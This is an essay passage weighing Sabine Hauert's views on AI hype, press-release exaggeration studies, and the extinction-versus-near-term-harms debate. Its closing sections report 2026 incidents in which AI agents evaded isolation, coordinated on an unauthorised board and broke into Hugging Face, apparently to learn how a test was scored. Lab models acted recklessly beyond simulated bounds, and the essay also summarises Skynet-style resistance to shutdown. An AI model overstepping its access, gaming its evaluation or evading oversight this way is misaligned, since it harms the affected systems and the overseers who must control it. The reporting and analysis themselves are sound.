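Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, but far less than they seem to have passed on. The "killer nanobots" line could also lead readers to make the same jump from animals to people about Hauert's research.

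This study could show only a correlation between exaggerated releases and exaggerated news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices and 312 releases, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019). For some releases they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may" or "might" for a correlation. To others they added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, and some releases got both changes. The control releases got a trivial edit, such as "drink" for "beverage".

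Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news stories when the team had tried to correct the claims, and in 52% when it hadn't. The effect is small, partly because press officers could refuse the changes and many of the control releases were already careful. In both groups, 55% of releases made the news, which is a more useful result for press officers who worry that careful claims will get less coverage. Press offices may also be improving without a trial. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported fewer overstated causal claims after the earlier research in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*.

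All of this evidence comes from health, and the percentages may not hold for AI. If the pattern holds, it supports Hauert's belief that researchers can improve the news, but weakens her case for blaming clicks and science fiction. It also suggests that having scientists check press releases would be an easier remedy than training them all to blog. That would work less well for AI because, as Brennen and Nielsen found, so much of the news is about companies' products, and a product launch often has no scientific paper to check it against.

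### Rewarding likes

Hauert's plan to count views and likes could encourage the hype she wants to reduce. In her own 2015 example, she compared a classic 1986 paper by Rodney Brooks, which had nearly 10,000 citations after 30 years, with a video of Sawyer, a robot made by Brooks's company Rethink Robotics, which had more than 60,000 views in a month. She asked which had done more to shape public discussion. The video may well have, but it was promoting a company's product, and Rethink Robotics closed in 2018. The number of views didn't measure how well the robot worked or whether factories wanted it.

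Hauert could reply that she wanted to add these measures to citations, which researchers can also chase, and that without some reward only enthusiasts will bother. She could also cite the health studies, in which exaggeration didn't clearly win more coverage. In Sumner and colleagues' data, though, exaggerated releases made the news about seven percentage points more often for all three types of exaggeration. Each difference could be due to chance, but the data don't rule out a real advantage. More importantly, those studies measured what news editors chose to cover, while likes come from people scrolling through a feed.

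Wilson describes the incentive to exaggerate. If excitement about AI collapses, the whole field suffers, but one researcher's restraint is unlikely to change how the public sees it, so a researcher who exaggerates gets the attention and shares the damage with everyone else. Hauert is right that employers should reward public work, but counting likes rewards the wrong part of it. A promotion panel could ask for one article or press release and compare it with the paper behind it. Sumner and colleagues needed three to four hours to compare each paper with its press release and news stories, which is practical for a single candidate but far too slow for everything a researcher posts.

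### Promotion and balance

In 2015 Hauert wanted the pooled money to help the field "speak more loudly". She noted that corporate interest groups were already lobbying regulators, for instance on drones, while few people were making a joint effort to promote robotics and AI research to the public. "This balance is badly needed", she wrote. But a campaign that a field funds to promote itself is public relations, even if every statement in it is true. The training has a similar double purpose. In *Online hands-on science communication training* (2024), Robohub advertised a session with Hauert and promised to demystify the technology and also to "increase the visibility and impact of your work". Daly's question about who benefits applies to both the campaign and the training.

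The best argument for this is that a discussion can be balanced even if each contributor isn't. If the public hears mostly alarm, people who know the technology can correct the picture by describing what it does well, just as a defence lawyer contributes to a fair trial without being neutral. But this works only if coverage really is mostly alarming. British news in 2018 leaned towards industry announcements, so more promotion would have made it less balanced.

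Robohub's record is better than the campaign plan would suggest, because it has published criticism of the field. In *Robotics needs to get political* (2015), Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, wrote that robotics "holds both promise and peril" and was too important to leave to free-market capitalism. Winfield had helped draft a British guide that listed 15 ethical hazards of robots, and wanted such principles to lead to standards and then laws. By contrast, Hauert's comment four months later said that one result of one-sided coverage was people "wondering whether laws should be passed" to control hypothetical technology.

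Hauert is most rigorous about benefits when she talks about her own specialty, swarm robotics. She said on *Complexity* that most algorithms designed for small groups of robots would break down in very large ones, and that a few faulty robots could push a group of a hundred into the wrong decision. She admitted that this contradicted "what we usually say in swarming", which is that swarms cope with huge numbers and with individual failures.

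She is less strict about benefits to society. In the *Nature* comment she wrote that she and her colleagues had spent years on systems that could help older people, improve health care and make jobs safer and more efficient. These benefits were predictions, as was the fear that robots would take people's jobs, and she gave no evidence for how likely or how near any of them was. She could fairly answer that engineers had prototypes for many of the benefits, whereas some of the feared machines existed only in films. The prototypes suggest that the benefits were possible, but real machines could also cause job losses. By the standard of AIhub's own tips, she should have stated the limitations of the benefits she listed, but she said only that the systems "could" bring them.

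## How does Hauert weigh near-term concerns against warnings of extinction?

When Hauert wrote her 2015 comment for *Nature*, she thought the public heard too much about several frightening ideas, including a threat to human existence. In 2023 many of the field's best-known researchers publicly warned of that threat. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. The one-sentence statement ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had helped to develop modern machine learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

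Hauert chaired a panel on the two appeals, and AIhub published the discussion on 6 July 2023. She said that "a lot of people in the community" thought existential threats were "perhaps far away, and a distraction". She was describing her colleagues' views to introduce a question, not giving her own opinion. She pointed out that many of the top people had signed the statement and asked whether anyone on the panel was really worried, adding, "I think we should also hear about that side." None of the other five panellists said yes, so the panel heard little from that side.

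Speaking for herself, Hauert discussed the effects of the warnings and did not argue that extinction was unlikely. "I worry about the public discourse profoundly," she said. She said that she and others had spent years explaining AI and the good it could do, and that one frightening idea was now skewing the whole discussion. She wanted policy questions to "also consider the near-term issues, not just far-term potential threats". This is milder than her 2016 complaint about people raising money to prevent a "robopocalypse", because she asked for a share of the attention and left room for people who work on extinction.

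In June 2023 Hauert was also a guest on Euronews' podcast episode *Generative AI*. Its introduction describes her as a scientist who "envisions a future reminiscent of Wall-E rather than Terminator", but doesn't quote her, so the comparison may be an editor's. It is an odd comparison, because the people in *Wall-E* have ruined the Earth and depend on machines for everything. If Hauert chose it, she was presumably thinking of the film's likeable robot. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London used the same film to warn about people losing the ability to think critically.

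### How far away?

The panel thought the threat remote partly because of what AI couldn't do in 2023. Oskar von Stryk of the Technical University of Darmstadt said that chatbots had no real understanding and would suddenly give a stupid answer to a deeper question. Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University said that ChatGPT was very bad at maths and far from developing innovative algorithms. Outside the panel, Tony Cohn of the University of Leeds said that language models couldn't reliably make complex plans. His comment appeared with Liakata's in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a collection of quotes for journalists.

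Three years later, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as Aaronson (October 2026) recounted, which undercut Kraus's example. Kraus's remark that "you can't predict anything" in AI has held up much better. The limits of today's systems are weak evidence about systems ten years away, and Sanmay Das, then of George Mason University, admitted on the panel to not foreseeing how fast language technology would improve.

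A better objection is that the people giving the warnings have rarely explained how extinction would happen. Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath complained to the Science Media Centre that the statement didn't mention a single scenario, and thought its authors should supply one. Three years later, Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) summarised a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, in which Jascha Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support. These gaps should lower confidence in precise forecasts of doom, but they don't show that the danger is remote, because a risk can be real even when it is described vaguely.

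Experts also still disagree. In October 2025, three of the five academics who answered the question in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) said no. Five people chosen by an editor can't represent a field, so their reasons matter more than the count. Shafiabady, who said yes, expected increasingly general models to make large-scale misuse more likely and to erode human control.

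The threat may deserve attention even if it is far off. Cohn thought that human-level general AI was "not imminent" but that the time to start planning for much more powerful systems was "certainly now".

### Does it draw attention from present harms?

Tom Dietterich gave the panel's clearest example of a present harm. Criminals had convinced a woman he knew that they had kidnapped her daughter, and let her talk to a synthetic version of the daughter. It took about an hour to discover the fraud. Dietterich called extinction "a distraction and a diversion" from such threats. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield made the same point to the Science Media Centre about biased software in policing and job interviews. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute went further and suggested that technology companies were using talk of extinction to divert attention from their own decisions.

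These are claims about cause and effect, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks them into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract from current harms. But ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did bring in money, people wouldn't necessarily care less about fraud or bias.

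Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction draw individual readers' attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either catastrophic risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

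The extinction headlines led people to rate AI's capability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also led people to rate AI as more capable of causing such harms, though this effect was weaker in the third. Overall, participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

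One result did support the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had seen the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the large number of tests (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance. Overall, the study is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop worrying about bias or jobs.

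It is weaker evidence about Hauert's concern, which was partly that funding should go "to the right place". A participant can rate both risks highly, but a funder who spends money on one can't spend the same money on the other. The participants also saw only a handful of headlines, whereas the public saw them for months. Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

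Governments' responses in late 2023 were mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI in October dealt with fraud, bias, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. At the British government's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects connected with catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026), a review, still treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question, though it accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple effect on individuals.

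Hauert herself mentioned that the warnings might help draw attention to near-term issues. She had seen several articles, in outlets such as the BBC and the *Guardian*, that urged readers to focus on those issues instead of extinction. Editors probably ran some of these articles because extinction was in the news.

People who want stricter rules for AI may have their own reasons to prefer the near-term concerns Hauert writes about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about harms to jobs, relationships and mental health raised public concern more than messages about extinction. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they had a practical interest in the answer. But their finding is about persuasion, and a risk that makes a poor campaign message can still be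 serious.

### Does it put people off the field?

Hauert's claim about recruitment has the least evidence behind it. She told the 2023 panel that she didn't know many people who would want to enter a field "branded as being an existential threat", and feared that this would hinder efforts to bring in "a broader community". Neither she nor anyone else on the panel cited enrolment figures or a survey. Total enrolment would be a poor test of her claim, because ChatGPT was making AI more fashionable in the same months and she was worried about who would join as well as how many. A better test would be to ask students who had considered AI but chosen another subject what put them off.

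The indirect evidence weakly suggests the opposite. In a discussion of regulation that AIhub published in November 2023, Carles Sierra of the Spanish research council CSIC said that new AI degrees were "popping up all over Europe". Universities presumably expected to fill them. Some students may even have enrolled because of the danger. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public should judge risks, mentions a 2023 *Washington Post* article on how elite universities such as Stanford "became fixated on the AI apocalypse".

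Hauert's route into robotics had little to do with the news. She told a panel on humanoids, published by AIhub in November 2026, that RoboCup, the robot football competition, first got her excited about robotics. The 2026 event had 55 humanoid teams. A student who has built a robot that can stay upright may not care much about an open letter on AI, though the letter could still discourage someone who has never had the chance to build one.

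### Would it lead to bad rules?

Finally, Hauert argued that fear could lead to hasty regulation. At a robotics conference, she had recently asked the British technology secretary for flexible rules that didn't "just put up barriers". She didn't want a "knee jerk reaction" that would lock newcomers out of the field.

She explained the problem better on the November 2023 panel, where she said that large companies can afford to work out how to license their products, "or find the loopholes", while a small company may never reach the market. She still thought that "some form of regulation makes a lot of sense" and didn't see how companies could possibly regulate themselves. She also raised the idea of sandboxes, safe places where engineers could try out robots with almost no regulation and learn which rules the machines needed.

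Hauert's worry about small companies is reasonable, but extinction had little to do with the law she was discussing. Sierra had been describing the European Union's AI Act, which had been in progress for about four years and singled out high-risk uses, such as software that marks students' work. Developers of such software would probably need certification from a national agency. These are near-term concerns, and Hauert approved when Sierra said that European politicians were talking about health, education and work. "It sounds grounded in the sectors," she said. So rules about the harms she wanted regulators to consider can also shut out newcomers if they are badly designed.

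Some panellists suspected that the barriers were partly intended. Dietterich divided the people behind the 2023 appeals into three groups. The first was organisations whose donors worry about existential threats, and Dietterich compared their statements to politicians' fundraising letters. The second was companies such as OpenAI, which critics accused of wanting rules that would keep competitors out. The third included Hinton, Bengio and many others, and Dietterich thought they were sincere but that the other two groups might be exploiting them.

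If someone benefits from a claim, that is a good reason to check it, as AIhub's own guide to hype advises, but it can't show that the claim is false. The same applies to Hauert and the panel, since AI researchers benefit when the public sees their field as safe and useful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* questions whether OpenAI was using warnings of extinction as a diversion, because the company's agreements seemed to restrict discussion of every kind of harm.

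Das gave the most thoughtful answer to Hauert's request for the other side. Das shared Dietterich's concern about money and incentives, and didn't put AI on the same scale as nuclear war or climate change. But when greatly respected colleagues signed such a statement, Das said, "it does make me question myself." That is a sensible response to expert disagreement, because the signatures are some evidence, though they would have been stronger if more of the signatories had explained their reasoning.

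### The Terminator comparison

Aitken told the Science Media Centre that superintelligent AI was "a familiar plotline" from Hollywood and "nonetheless false". But an idea's appearance in films isn't evidence for or against it. Hollywood has also made films about asteroids hitting the Earth, and astronomers track asteroids because some could hit it.

Many people who warn of extinction dislike the comparison too. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest to give such warnings, complained in 2018 about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. Perlongo of Robohub, on the opposite side of the debate, had made the same complaint in 2016. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that films had damaged work on the risk by making people imagine robots that deeply loathe humanity.

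skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks they are giving away a good example. In the first *Terminator* film, the military computer Skynet attacks because it has classed all people as a threat, and in the sequel it does so after its operators try to switch it off. Hatred doesn't come into it. This is close to what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to protect themselves and gain resources. According to skluug, the real worry has the same two parts as the film, namely that AI may become more powerful than people and may not share their goals.

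In the essay, skluug grants that time-travelling assassins are silly and that a war against a far more intelligent machine wouldn't be a fair fight. The essay is right about the plot, and skluug shows that both critics and campaigners have dismissed a film they misremember. But there is little in it about probability. Two things that "may" happen don't make a catastrophe likely, and skluug admits to having no relevant expertise.

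The comparison therefore helps readers understand the worry but gives them no reason to believe it. Perlongo's objection still applies to ordinary robot stories, where a picture of a metal skeleton misleads readers about the machine. In an article about losing control of AI, the same picture conveys the idea roughly correctly, even though it misrepresents the robot's body.

*Big bang, low bar* makes a stronger case for taking extinction seriously. It replies to a June 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". When the possible loss is large enough, even a fairly low probability justifies attention. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome such as human extinction from human-level AI. That figure is a guess, but it would have to be far too high for ignoring the subject to be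 reasonable.

### Break-ins and resignations

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, which lasted several days. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

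Anthropic (September 2026) described four break-ins by its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

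Warnings also came from inside AI labs. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an "online panic" in September after Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026), Coxon had warned of human extinction and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. Dietterich's suspicions about fundraising and market share don't easily explain why someone would give up a job to say this. Staff may also know about models that outsiders haven't seen, though Hubinger's figure is still a personal estimate.

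These events are hard to fit into Hauert's division between near-term and far-term threats. A break-in at a real company is a near-term harm, and in 2023 Dietterich had called the new threats "more cybersecurity" than existential. But the agents got round human-made barriers in pursuit of a goal, as people worried about extinction had predicted. The two kinds of risk can also increase each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI could make other catastrophes more likely. Martyn Thomas of Gresham College gave the Science Media Centre the example of AI disinformation escalating a conflict into nuclear war.

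None of this shows that extinction is likely. Both companies had set their models hacking tasks, and going too far in a hacking test is much easier than defeating every human attempt to regain control. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do that, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed some ability to evade oversight and reach real systems. Calling the whole subject science fiction is therefore no longer accurate, though the most important steps remain hypothetical.

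Hauert doesn't appear to have commented publicly on extinction since 2023, or on the 2026 incidents. Her later panel remarks are on other subjects. In May 2026, for example, during AIhub's panel on "world models" (models that predict how a scene will change), she asked why the field used "such big terminology all the time".

Hauert's most relevant later comments come from a discussion of AI agents that AIhub published in August 2025. She liked the idea of many narrow agents, because engineers might find each one easier to verify, and suggested that this approach might be "anti-AGI", the opposite of building one system that can do everything. On the same panel, Dietterich warned that people were "just not prepared" for agents that interfere with one another's goals. A year later, OpenAI's agents coordinated to pursue goals that they couldn't have achieved individually, according to InfoQ's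 summary, *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Swarm engineers try to produce that effect on purpose, and checking each agent separately would not have been enough to rule it out.
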